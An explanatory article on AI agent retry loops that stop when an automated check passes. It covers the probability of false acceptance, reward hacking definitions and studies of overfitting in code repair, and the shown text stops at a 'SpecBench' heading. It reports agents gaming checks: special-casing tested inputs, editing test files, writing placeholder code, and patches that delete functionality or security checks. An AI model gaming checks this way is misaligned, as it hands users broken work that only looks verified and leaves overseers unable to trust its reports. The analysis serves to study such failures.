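# Agent loops that retry until a check passes: when a pass means the work is correct

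## What a retry loop with an automated check is

In a retry loop, an AI agent produces an output, an automated check accepts or rejects it, and the agent tries again after each rejection. The agent is usually a language model with access to tools such as a file editor and a terminal. The loop ends when the check accepts an output or when the allotted time or money runs out. Programmers use retry loops mostly for software, because a computer can run a program and compare the result with an expected one, but they work for anything that a script or another model can grade.

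Suppose a user asks an agent for a function that decides whether a year is a leap year under the Gregorian calendar. The rule is that 4 must divide the year, and that a century year counts only if 400 divides it. Three unit tests (short programs that call the function and compare its answer with an expected one) decide whether the work is done. They expect "yes" for 2024, "no" for 2023 and "yes" for 2000. This function passes all three and is correct:

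```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

This one also passes all three, and it is wrong:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

The second function ignores the exception for century years, so it gives the wrong answer for 1900 and 2100, but no test covers either year. A loop that stops at the first pass will return whichever function comes first.

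### The parts of the loop

Most retry loops are variations on a few lines:

```
memory = empty
repeat at most N times:
    candidate = generate(task, memory)
    verdict, feedback = check(candidate)
    if verdict is "accept":
        return candidate
    memory = update(memory, candidate, feedback)
return "no candidate accepted"
```

The generator is the agent, and each output it submits is a candidate. The verifier, or check, may be a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring script or a language model acting as judge. Its feedback can be a simple rejection or a full error message ("expected yes for 2000, got no"). Memory is whatever carries over from earlier attempts to the next one. The stopping rule is the line that returns an accepted candidate, and the budget, N, is the maximum number of attempts.

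*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reduces the loop to a worker, a gate and a budget, and requires that the worker have no write access to the gate. Without this requirement, an agent could pass the three leap-year tests by changing the expected answers.

The budget matters when the goal is unreachable. *Knowing When to Stop* (Li, 2026), an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes a test in which Li told Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to bring a web page to a score of 100 on Lighthouse, a tool that rates web pages. Li had added a server delay that capped the score near 89. The first $1.40 of computation raised the score from 26 to 89, and the remaining $2.84 brought no improvement. The agent correctly declared the goal impossible around the fifth try, but the model acting as verifier sent it back to work 14 times.

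A loop also needs a way to report failure. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes a pilot with question-answering agents on an 8-billion-parameter model. Without a verifier, the agents answered none of ten questions, and every run continued until it hit a step cap or token limit. With simple checks and a rule for giving up, they answered eight and declined the other two. The pilot covers only 47 runs and measured how agents stop more than how often they are right.

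### Resampling, refinement and keeping the best

The simplest loop, called resampling, leaves the memory empty, so each attempt is independent of earlier ones. The probability that the first accepted function is correct depends on how often the agent writes each kind of function and how often the check accepts each kind.

In refinement, the agent uses the memory to revise earlier attempts in response to the feedback. Suppose its first leap-year function rejects all century years, so the test for 2000 fails. The agent could add the missing rule about 400, delete the century rule, or add a special case for 2000. All three changes pass the tests, but only the first follows the rule as the user stated it. The special case is right for every year from 1601 to 2399, which may be good enough for some purposes. Refinement pressure is the push that repeated rejection gives an agent to change its output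 until it passes, whether or not the changes repair the work.

One well-known loop is a single line of Unix shell, `while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`, which repeatedly feeds the same instructions to a coding agent. Huntley (2025), in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, used it to build a programming language. Each iteration starts with an empty context window, so the memory is kept on disk, in the code, the specifications and a running to-do list. The line has no stopping rule. Within each iteration, the agent runs the tests for the part it has just changed and commits the code when they pass. Huntley calls tests, type checkers and similar tools "back pressure". Claude often wrote placeholder code, which Huntley attributed to training that rewards code for compiling, and an emphatic instruction against it was added to the prompt.

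In other loops, the check returns a score instead of a pass or fail, and the loop keeps the best candidate so far. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) applies this to training a small language model. An agent edits the file that contains the model and its training code, trains the model for five minutes and measures its error on validation text. It may not edit the evaluation code. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent commits the change if the error falls, restores the previous version if it rises, and is instructed never to stop. The five-minute limit applies to each training run, not to the whole loop, although some press coverage mentions a stopping criterion. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports 700 experiments in two days and 20 useful changes, which together sped up the training of a larger model by 11%. The result on the larger model is more convincing because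 the loop had selected the changes on a smaller one.

A loop that keeps the attempt with the best score can discard a more accurate function in favour of a less accurate one, as the leap-year case shows. A function that rejects all century years passes two of the three tests and is right for 399 of the 400 years from 1801 to 2200. A function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests but is right for only 305 of those years.

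*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine-learning agent that also keeps the best score but searches more widely. The agent, also called AIDE, stores every program and its score in a tree, where each branch is an attempt to improve on its parent. AIDE chooses each step by a fixed rule. It drafts new programs until it has enough starting points, debugs a broken program up to a limited depth, and otherwise makes a single change to a working program, typically the best one. The language model receives a summary of past attempts instead of the full log. After N steps, AIDE returns the program s with the highest score h(s), where h is the evaluator. Jiang and colleagues tested AIDE on Kaggle data-science competitions, using test cases whose answers AIDE never saw and which were separate from the validation data it used to score its own programs. Held-out tests follow the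 same idea. They test the same specification, but the agent never sees them or gets feedback from them.

### What the check accepts, what the task requires and what the user wants

All these designs return a candidate because a check favoured it. How good a reason that is depends on how three sets of possible outputs overlap: those the check accepts, those that meet the specification (the task's stated requirements), and those the user actually wants.

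Code can match the request as written and still be wrong for the user. Suppose a historian who works on Russian records from before 1918 asks for a leap-year function and writes "Gregorian" out of habit. Russia still used the Julian calendar then, in which every fourth year is a leap year, so 1900 had a 29 February. A function that correctly follows the Gregorian rule would not count 1900 as a leap year, and so would be wrong for these records.

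| Function | Passes the three tests | Meets the specification | Right for Russian records before 1918 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gregorian rule | yes | yes | no |
| Every fourth year | yes | no | yes |
| "Yes" for 2000 and 2024 only | yes | no | no |

A candidate is correct if it meets the specification, so the function here is correct even though it is of no use to the person who ordered it. Real specifications also contain mistakes. Huntley took a month to notice that the specification for the new language defined one keyword twice, for opposing purposes, and the loop had wasted a lot of time on it. A developer whose account appears in HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* wrote half a page about what they wanted, let one loop turn it into specifications and another build from them, and read neither the specifications nor the code. The product was poor, and the specifications turned out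 to be "way off base", which no check against them could have caught.

A false acceptance occurs when the verifier accepts a candidate that does not do the intended task, and α is the rate of false acceptance among wrong candidates. A false rejection occurs when the verifier rejects a correct candidate. The verifier accepts correct candidates at rate β, so the rate of false rejection is 1 − β. A sound verifier never accepts a candidate that violates the stated specification, so α = 0 relative to that specification. A check that rejects everything is sound, so a useful check also needs a β well above zero.

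α depends on which wrong candidates the check receives, so it is not a fixed property of the check. Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged finished work in known ways and counted how often their gates still accepted it. After they repaired the gates against one collection of defects, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged outputs. When they introduced a new family of defects without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3%. An agent that revises its work after each rejection may likewise produce errors that the check's author never thought of.

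The stopping rule therefore guarantees only that the returned candidate belongs to the first set. Whether it also belongs to the second set depends on α and on what the agent tends to produce, and whether it belongs to the third also depends on the specification.

### Reward hacking, gaming and overfitting

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy without achieving the goal that the proxy stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. It compares policies, meaning ways of acting. Let J₁(π) be the average proxy reward that a policy π earns and J₂(π) the average true reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

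J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the reward functions are unhackable.

Suppose two agents write leap-year functions. The first writes the full rule half the time and something that fails the tests the other half, so its code passes and is correct 50% of the time. The second always writes a function that treats every fourth year as a leap year, so its code always passes and is never correct. This check is hackable because the second agent passes the tests more often, even though the first meets the specification more often.

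An incomplete proxy can still be harmless. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a reward for the attic and the bedroom alone is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. However, they prove that if the set of possible policies includes every policy, even those that choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. For any finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.

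The definition depends only on whether some harmful step exists, not on how likely an agent is to take it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises the definition as too restrictive and proposes that reward hacking should require true reward below some threshold. The definition also misses a way that retry loops can fail. The two functions at the start of this section both pass, so the tests rank them equally, and the definition does not count a tie as hacking. But a loop that stops at the first pass can still return the wrong function.

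The formal definition also leaves out intent, which much of the empirical literature depends on. Overfitting to the check means producing work that passes the check but fails the specification, whether or not the agent meant to. Gaming the check means getting accepted by exploiting a weakness of the verifier instead of doing the task. The function that handles only 2000 and 2024 is hard to explain except as gaming, and so is an edit to the test file. But the same every-fourth-year function could come from an agent that did not know the century rule or from one that knew the rule and saw that the tests did not cover it.

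Researchers define reward hacking differently. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) counts any shortfall on held-out tests relative to visible ones, which includes honest failures to make separate features work together. Studies of test manipulation count only exploits. The first kind of study can therefore report a far higher rate of reward hacking than the second, even when the agents behaved the same way.

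### Repeatable is not the same as right

Engineers often prefer deterministic checks, such as compilers and test suites, to a language model's opinion because a deterministic check gives the same result on the same candidate every time, provided that the candidate itself behaves the same way. But as Afoud and Wu write, "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". The check tests one condition, and it accepts any candidate whose errors fall outside that condition.

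If whoever wrote the leap-year tests added a fourth that wrongly expected "yes" for 2100, the suite would always reject correct functions and accept the one that treats every fourth year as a leap year. β would then be 0, and however many attempts the loop made, it could only accept a wrong answer or use up its budget. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a subtler fault in one of their own gates, which was meant to catch invented legal citations. The gate built its search pattern from the list of genuine references, so it never examined a made-up case from a reporter (a series of law reports) that was missing from the list. They also prove that their system never marks a job as done without a recorded verdict for every step, but they note that this shows only that the verdict exists, not that the work deserved it.

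### Why the check is often the only reviewer

A person who read every accepted function would catch many of these errors, but by 2026 reading all the code had become difficult for a growing share of software. Zhao and colleagues observe that agents on long projects write more code than any developer can meaningfully review, which leaves the test suite as the only oversight. According to the blog post *Loop Engineering* (2026), Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, has said that he no longer prompts the agent directly and instead runs loops that prompt it. Anthropic has built the retry loop into Claude Code as a command, `/goal`. The user states a condition, and a model checks after each turn whether it holds. Anthropic's guide, *Loop engineering*, recommends criteria that a machine can check, such as the number of tests passed, along with an explicit cap on turns.

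An automated check is still an improvement on the agent's own word. According to Bhardwaj and colleagues, the most widely used agent frameworks end a step when the agent says it is done. Loops can also produce very good work. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), coding agents started from an empty stub and built software that aligns noisy transcripts of Quran recitation with the canonical text, making hundreds of decisions with no human watching. The best result beat a pipeline that engineers had refined by hand for months by a factor of about ten on held-out data, and it has replaced that pipeline in production.

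## Resampling until a pass: how often the accepted answer is right

Suppose an agent writes the full Gregorian rule on 60% of its tries, the every-fourth-year rule on 10%, and something that fails the three tests on the other 30%. If each try starts afresh, a loop limited to ten tries almost always ends in a pass, because all ten candidates fail only about six times in a million. Six passes in seven are correct. That proportion is the same whether the pass comes on the first try or the tenth, and raising the limit to a thousand tries would not improve it.

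To see why, let p be the chance that a candidate is correct. One try ends in a correct acceptance with probability pβ and in a false acceptance with probability (1 − p)α, so the check accepts something with probability

s = pβ + (1 − p)α.

To return a correct answer on try k, the loop must first go through k − 1 rejections, which has probability (1 − s)^(k−1), and then draw a correct candidate that the check accepts, which has probability pβ. A wrong answer on try k needs the same k − 1 rejections. The factor for the rejections therefore cancels, and

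P(correct | accepted) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

whatever the value of k. The chance of at least one acceptance in n tries is 1 − (1 − s)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Extra tries produce more passes, but none of those passes is any more reliable.

In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) multiplies the chance that an accepted answer is correct, pβ/s, by the chance that the loop accepts any answer in n tries, 1 − (1 − s)^n. The product is the chance that the loop returns a correct answer, and it levels off at pβ/s as n grows. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the n candidates is correct, keeps rising towards 1. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of research on AI budgets, therefore argues for measuring coverage and the accuracy of returned answers separately. The difference is small when the loop has few tries and a good check, because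 the chance of any false acceptance in n tries is at most nα. With five tries and α = 0.001, false acceptances lower the chance of returning a correct answer by at most half a percentage point.

False rejections matter most when the agent has few tries. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a language model judged each patch. With a single try per issue, discarding the patches it rejected lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some of those patches were correct and the agent could not try again.

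The acceptance formula is easier to use in terms of odds, meaning the chance that an answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong:

odds after acceptance = odds before acceptance × β/α.

In the leap-year example, the odds that a function is correct are 1.5 to 1 before the check (0.6 to 0.4). The tests accept every correct function and a quarter of the wrong ones, so β/α = 4 and the odds after a pass are 1.5 × 4, or 6 to 1. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) calls this rule the verification odds law and builds a general theory of unreliable problem-solvers on it.

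The odds form separates the agent's contribution from the check's. A check that accepts every right answer (β = 1) and 5% of wrong ones (α = 0.05) multiplies the odds by 20 for every agent. With this check, 95% of accepted answers are correct if the agent is right half the time, but only 17% are if the agent is right 1% of the time. A check that accepts right and wrong candidates equally often leaves the odds unchanged. If the check is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, every accepted answer is correct, however rarely the agent succeeds.

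### What a second check adds

A user who distrusts one check can require candidates to pass two. If the checks err independently, given whether the candidate is correct, their β/α ratios multiply. For the agent that is right 1% of the time, a second check with β = 1 and α = 0.05 raises the share of passing answers that are correct from 17% to 80%, and a third raises it to almost 99%. Aksu proves that the number of independent checks needed grows only logarithmically as the error the user tolerates shrinks.

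Adding a second check makes the search longer. This agent passes one check after 17 tries on average but needs about 80 to pass both, because the second check removes most of the false passes that would have ended the loop. Real checks also reject some correct work, so three checks that each accept 90% of correct candidates together accept only 73%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) points out that running the checks one after another and stopping at the first rejection avoids some of the checking without changing which candidates pass.

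It is hard to write a second check that is independent of the first. A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year can pass one suite of tests and then pass a second that covers 1996, 2019 and 2400. A single test for 1900, which was not a leap year, would have caught the error that the whole second suite missed.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* models this by giving each candidate its own chance U of passing one check. The candidate then passes t checks with probability U^t, and the overall rate is the average of U^t over candidates. Suppose that 4% of wrong candidates always pass the check and the rest pass about 1% of the time, so that α = 0.05. A second check from the same source then lowers the rate of false acceptance only to 0.04. For the agent that is right 1% of the time, this raises the share of correct passes from 17% to 20%, whereas a second independent check would have raised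 it to 80%. More checks from the same source would not raise the share much above 20%.

*Verification Trap* (2026) found such a blind spot in code generation. A model working from a false premise about the task wrote tests to choose among 64 candidate programs. On MBPP, a benchmark of simple Python tasks, writing more tests reduced wrong selections only modestly because every new test relied on the same premise.

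Iyengar measured something similar with eight language models acting as judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so β/α fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Whether additional judgments are worth using therefore has to be measured on the task at hand.

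### When some tasks are harder than others

So far p has been the same for every task. In a real backlog, tasks vary widely in difficulty, so the number of tries a loop takes to get a pass is evidence about whether the accepted answer is right.

Suppose half the tasks are easy for the agent (p = 0.5), half are hard (p = 0.01), and the check has α = 0.05 and β = 1. On each try, the check accepts a candidate for 52.5% of the easy tasks still running and about 6% of the hard ones. The easy tasks therefore finish sooner, so those that remain are mostly hard.

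| Try | Hard tasks among those still running | Correct among passes on this try | Tasks passed so far | Correct among all passes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 87% | 29% | 87% |
| 2 | 66% | 81% | 44% | 85% |
| 3 | 80% | 71% | 53% | 83% |
| 5 | 94% | 45% | 62% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 18% | 73% | 71% |
| No limit | | | 100% | 56% |

On the first try, 87% of passes are correct ((0.5 + 0.01) / (0.525 + 0.0595)). An easy task reaches the tenth try with probability 0.475⁹, about 0.001, and a hard one with probability 0.9405⁹, about 0.58. Weighting the same terms by these probabilities gives 18% for passes on the tenth try. With unlimited retries, every task ends in a pass and 56% of the answers are correct, the average of 95% for easy tasks and 17% for hard ones. Removing a ten-try limit adds about 5 correct answers and 23 wrong ones per 100 tasks.

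A late pass is therefore weaker evidence than an early one, even though the agent and the check haven't changed. A log that records only the final "accepted" doesn't show this difference, so it helps to record the number of tries too.

This conclusion assumes that tasks vary in difficulty but not in the quality of their checks, whereas real backlogs vary in both. If p is 0.1 for every task, but half the tasks have a sound check and half have a poor one with α = 0.5, the poorly checked tasks leave the loop first, mostly with wrong answers. In that case, 31% of first-try passes are correct, compared with 99% of tenth-try passes.

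In practice, problems differ widely in difficulty. According to Iyengar, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard for it, it would solve 96% of them within ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model helps less than one might hope, since different models tend to fail on the same problems. On SWE-bench Verified, 175 submitted agent systems all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues.

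### When another try is worth making

A stopping rule needs three more numbers. Let V be the value of a correct answer, H the harm of a false acceptance and c the cost of a try, and let giving up count as zero. If s is the chance that the next try passes and r the chance that such a pass is correct, another try is worth making when

s(rV − (1 − r)H) > c.

If tries cost nothing, the condition becomes r/(1 − r) > H/V, which means the odds that a pass is correct must exceed the ratio of harm to value.

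For a task with a known p, r and s are the same on every try, so a loop that is worth starting is worth continuing until it passes. When the difficulty is unknown, each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard, which lowers both r and s. In the backlog above, if tries are free and H equals V, another try is worthwhile only while r is over 50%, so the loop should stop after four tries. If H is four times V, r must be over 80%, and the loop should stop after two tries. If H is eight times V, the loop should not start. Computing costs also lower the limit. If H equals V and each try costs one twentieth of V, the limit falls from four tries to three.

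A user who doubts a late pass can run a stronger check instead of giving up. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out when that makes sense. Let w be the chance that a candidate is correct given the weaker check's result. If accepting a wrong answer is a times as bad as running the stronger check, and rejecting a correct one is b times as bad, the stronger check is the best choice when w lies between 1/b and 1 − 1/a. With a = b = 5, those limits are 20% and 80%. For the backlog, this means the user accepts passes from the first two tries, runs the stronger check on passes from the third to the eighth, and discards anything later. The stronger check could be a person's review, and the rule would then reserve the reviewer's time for the passes most in doubt.

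### Measurements on code

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, gave the first careful account of this limit. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with few tests each. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests, then used the much larger extended suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to judge whether it was correct. For most models they used at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

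The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so those models could not match its accuracy however many times they retried.

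Stroebl and colleagues then scored the results with a penalty for false acceptances. A correct program scored 1 point, a false acceptance lost between 0 and 8, and finding nothing scored 0. The best number of tries was often under 10, even with no penalty for computation. When a false acceptance lost 4 points, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models in the main comparison, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough penalties, it was zero. The best limit was low because, as in the backlog example, most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the share of wrong answers among the passes rose with the number of tries. It rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gently for the Code Llama models, a difference that Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

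The theoretical model follows the same logic, with an estimate of the task's difficulty that changes after each rejection. In its values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, Llama solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the check accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the stopping rule allows two tries if H equals V, one if H is twice V, and none if H is ten times V.

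The arithmetic does not depend on these particular numbers. They come from models from 2024 and earlier on tasks with thin tests, so they are a poor guide to the right budget for a current agent. Some of the failures are also debatable, because the task descriptions often leave edge cases open, such as what to do with an empty list.

The link between weak models and false acceptances is easy to misread because "false positive rate" can mean two things. Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. It can also mean α, the share of wrong programs that the check accepts. Iyengar reanalyzed their HumanEval data and found that α rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are presumably closer to a correct program and so harder for a short test suite to catch.

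Both findings can be true because p strongly affects the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and a strong one 90%, each with its own α from above, and β = 1 for both. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Weak models return worse code because they rarely write correct programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of their mistakes. When the agent in a loop is upgraded, an α measured with the old model is therefore probably too low for the new one.

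### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, found a related problem in mathematics, where automatic checks usually compare only the final answer with a reference. They had people read solutions with the right answer and mark those with skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations or misunderstood concepts. The solutions came from open Llama and Qwen2.5-Math models, on sets of 90 to 100 problems from three benchmarks.

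As the models produced more solutions per problem, the automatic and human scores both generally rose, but the gap between them remained. Flawed solutions were more common on harder benchmarks, and more common among general-purpose models than among models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had a lower rate of flawed solutions than Llama 3.1 70B, which is more than forty times its size. The most inflated measure was pass@N, which counts a problem as solved if any of N solutions reaches the right answer. It yielded many more right answers than picking the solution that a separate scoring model rated highest, but a much larger share of them came from bad reasoning.

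These are false acceptances if the specification calls for an argument the user can reuse, but not if it calls only for the number. The study also leaves out models trained to reason at length, which have since become standard, so its rates may not hold for them. The persistent gap is still what the acceptance formula predicts when a check tests only one feature of an answer.

### Adjustable checks and planned budgets

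*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) says that most earlier studies of choosing the best of N answers assumed an accurate verifier. Researchers have since worked out what happens when an inaccurate verifier gives a score and the user can choose how high a score counts as a pass.

A stricter threshold lowers both the share of wrong answers that pass (α) and the share of correct answers that pass (β). The verifier's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the β available at each α. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given question, the accuracy of resampling depends only on this curve and on p, the chance that a single try is correct. If p = 0.01 and a loose threshold gives α = 0.05 and β = 0.9, then 15% of accepted answers are correct, and the loop needs 17 tries on average. If a strict threshold on the same verifier gives α =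 0.001 and β = 0.3, then 75% of accepted answers are correct, but the loop needs about 250 tries. A larger budget of tries can therefore improve accuracy if the user also makes the threshold stricter.

Tightening the threshold can raise accuracy only up to a limit. As the threshold tightens, β/α, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, approaches the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, where the verifier accepts almost nothing. If that slope is finite, some wrong answers score as well as the best correct ones, and accuracy stays below 100%. Sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score has the same limit. For verifiers whose ROC curve has the usual concave shape, resampling until an answer meets the threshold is at least as accurate as keeping the best of N, for the same average number of tries.

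Dorner and colleagues also prove that eventual accuracy cannot be predicted from the results of a few tries, because early gains depend on the opposite end of the curve from eventual accuracy. In their tests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, verifiers built on a 4-billion-parameter and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model did equally well at small budgets and differed only at larger ones. A team that picks its verifier in a short trial could therefore pick the wrong one for long runs.

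Iyengar turns the theory into a planning method. The user first labels a small pilot, for instance 32 candidates per task, to estimate how difficulty and the check's errors vary. The method then decides how many candidates to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much checking to do. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short of it in at least one case. But the score treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so another try can never lower the expected score. Users who prefer no answer to a wrong one also need the stopping rule.

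### What the result assumes

The acceptance formula requires that tries on a given task be independent and that p, α and β stay the same from one try to the next. Plain resampling with the same model, prompt and check comes close to this. A misleading prompt may make every try fail in the same way, but the formula still holds, with p near zero for that task. It no longer holds if one candidate influences the next or if someone changes the tests partway through.

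Refinement violates both assumptions, because the agent builds each candidate from the last one and the check's feedback on it. Repairs can damage correct work as well as fix mistakes. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the acceptance rate can keep rising while the share of valid answers falls.

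## Refining with feedback: how outputs come to fit the check

With resampling, a wrong answer passes only if the check happens to miss its errors. An agent that refines its work also learns from each rejection something about what the check covers, and it can use that to fix the work or just to get it accepted.

### How a failure message steers the next edit

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Django, a Python framework for building websites. According to a bug report, Django's admin pages displayed JSON data in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of with JSON's double quotes. A language model wrote a patch, which failed a test that checked this one value. The model then revised the patch to call Python's standard JSON function directly and to show the placeholder for an empty field whenever that function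 raised an error. The revised patch passed that test but failed the project's own test, which the model had not seen. The project's test includes a value that JSON cannot represent, and it requires the page to show that value in Python's notation instead of hiding it.

The failure message contained one input and its expected output, so the model edited the code to produce that output. The test never ran the new error-handling code, so no failure message could show that it was wrong, and the loop stopped once the test passed. Feedback corrects only the behaviour that the tests exercise, so any errors elsewhere remain.

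The same thing happens in very large programs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines. Its developers checked it against more than 900 test programs from GCC, an established compiler, and it passes all of them. When Zhao and colleagues tested it on other programs, it handled over 97% of the valid ones, but it also compiled programs that C forbids, such as one that declares the same variable twice. GCC's collection contains only valid programs, so Claude never got a failure message for accepting an invalid one.

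Ahmed and colleagues measured how often this happens by running a repair loop on 449 issues from real Python projects, using tests that a model had generated from the issue reports. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first patch passed the generated test on 229 issues, and 22% of those patches failed the projects' own tests. The other 220 issues went through up to 15 rounds of refinement, in which the model could change the patch or the generated test. Only 22 of these issues ended with a patch that passed the generated test, and 14 of those patches (64%) failed the projects' own tests.

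Feedback does not explain all of the difference between 22% and 64%. The loop received only issues on which the first patch had failed. These were probably harder, so patches that passed the check would have been less reliable even under resampling. When Ahmed and colleagues reduced the feedback to a bare pass or fail, 8 of the 14 patches that passed the check still failed the projects' tests. These numbers are too small to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of harder issues.

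### Reusing the same tests

Statisticians face the same problem when they test one idea after another on the same data. Suppose a quiz has 20 yes-or-no questions on a subject the agent knows nothing about, and a pass requires 20 correct answers. A set of random guesses passes about once in a million tries. Now suppose the agent can change one answer at a time and learn whether its score rose or fell, keeping each change that raises the score and undoing the others. After trying one change per question, it has all 20 answers right, but it would still get only about 10 right on 20 new questions.

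*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a general account of this effect. Data that an analyst has set aside gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy if the analyst chose the model without looking at that data. A fair estimate is no longer guaranteed once the choice depends on earlier results from the same data.

The possible damage depends on how much the feedback reveals. If all the feedback so far fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and so at most 2^k candidates that the agent could submit next (leaving aside its own random choices). Suppose that each of these, fixed in advance, would have at most a chance δ of passing undeservedly. Then the chance that the agent's actual candidate does so is at most

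2^k × δ.

In the quiz, δ is 1/2^20 and each "higher" or "lower" adds one bit. The bound therefore reaches 1 after 20 changes, which is also when the agent has all the answers.

By this measure, a rejection with no explanation provides almost no information. The check gives the same answer every time until the first pass, so only one sequence of feedback is possible up to that point. The chance of a false acceptance within n tries is therefore at most nδ, much as it is for resampling. An error message of a few hundred characters can contain more than a thousand bits, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything.

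Dwork and colleagues show the effect in a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could predict new labels better than chance. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was strong enough in each, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on the held-out examples, although its true accuracy was 50%. Using those examples just once to choose attributes had made them an unreliable test.

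The bound describes the worst case, and random labels come close to it because there is nothing to learn from them except the test itself. Software tests also carry information about the task. A leap-year function that fails on the year 2000 has broken a real rule, and an agent that reads the failure may recall that rule. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much agents overfit in practice.

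### What automatic program repair found first

Software engineers encountered this problem before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a repair tool for C programs, deletes lines or copies them from elsewhere in the program, scores each variant by the tests it passes, and builds new variants from the best ones. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. For 37 of the 55 defects supposedly fixed, no reported patch gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that did give the right outputs on the test inputs, 104 amounted to removing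 functionality, for instance by making a function return early. Some patches in the study also removed security checks.

Qi and colleagues then built a tool called Kali that does little except remove functionality. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for 3, more than GenProg on both counts. When they reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its bad patches, it produced no patches.

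These failures came more from weak tests and a weak generator than from feedback. GenProg's possible edits included correct patches for very few of the defects. Its scores also gave it little guidance. Most defects had a single failing test, so a variant that almost fixed the defect scored no better than the original program.

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured overfitting more directly. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a model solution. They used GenProg and a similar tool to repair the programs against the instructor's tests, and held out the generated tests to check the patches. Among patches that passed all the instructor's tests, the median patch passed only 75%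 of the held-out tests. Smaller test suites led to worse patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, repair was more likely to break untested behaviour than to fix it.

The students overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than they did. Students could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many tests had passed but not which ones. This is close to the feedback in the quiz.

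### SpecBench

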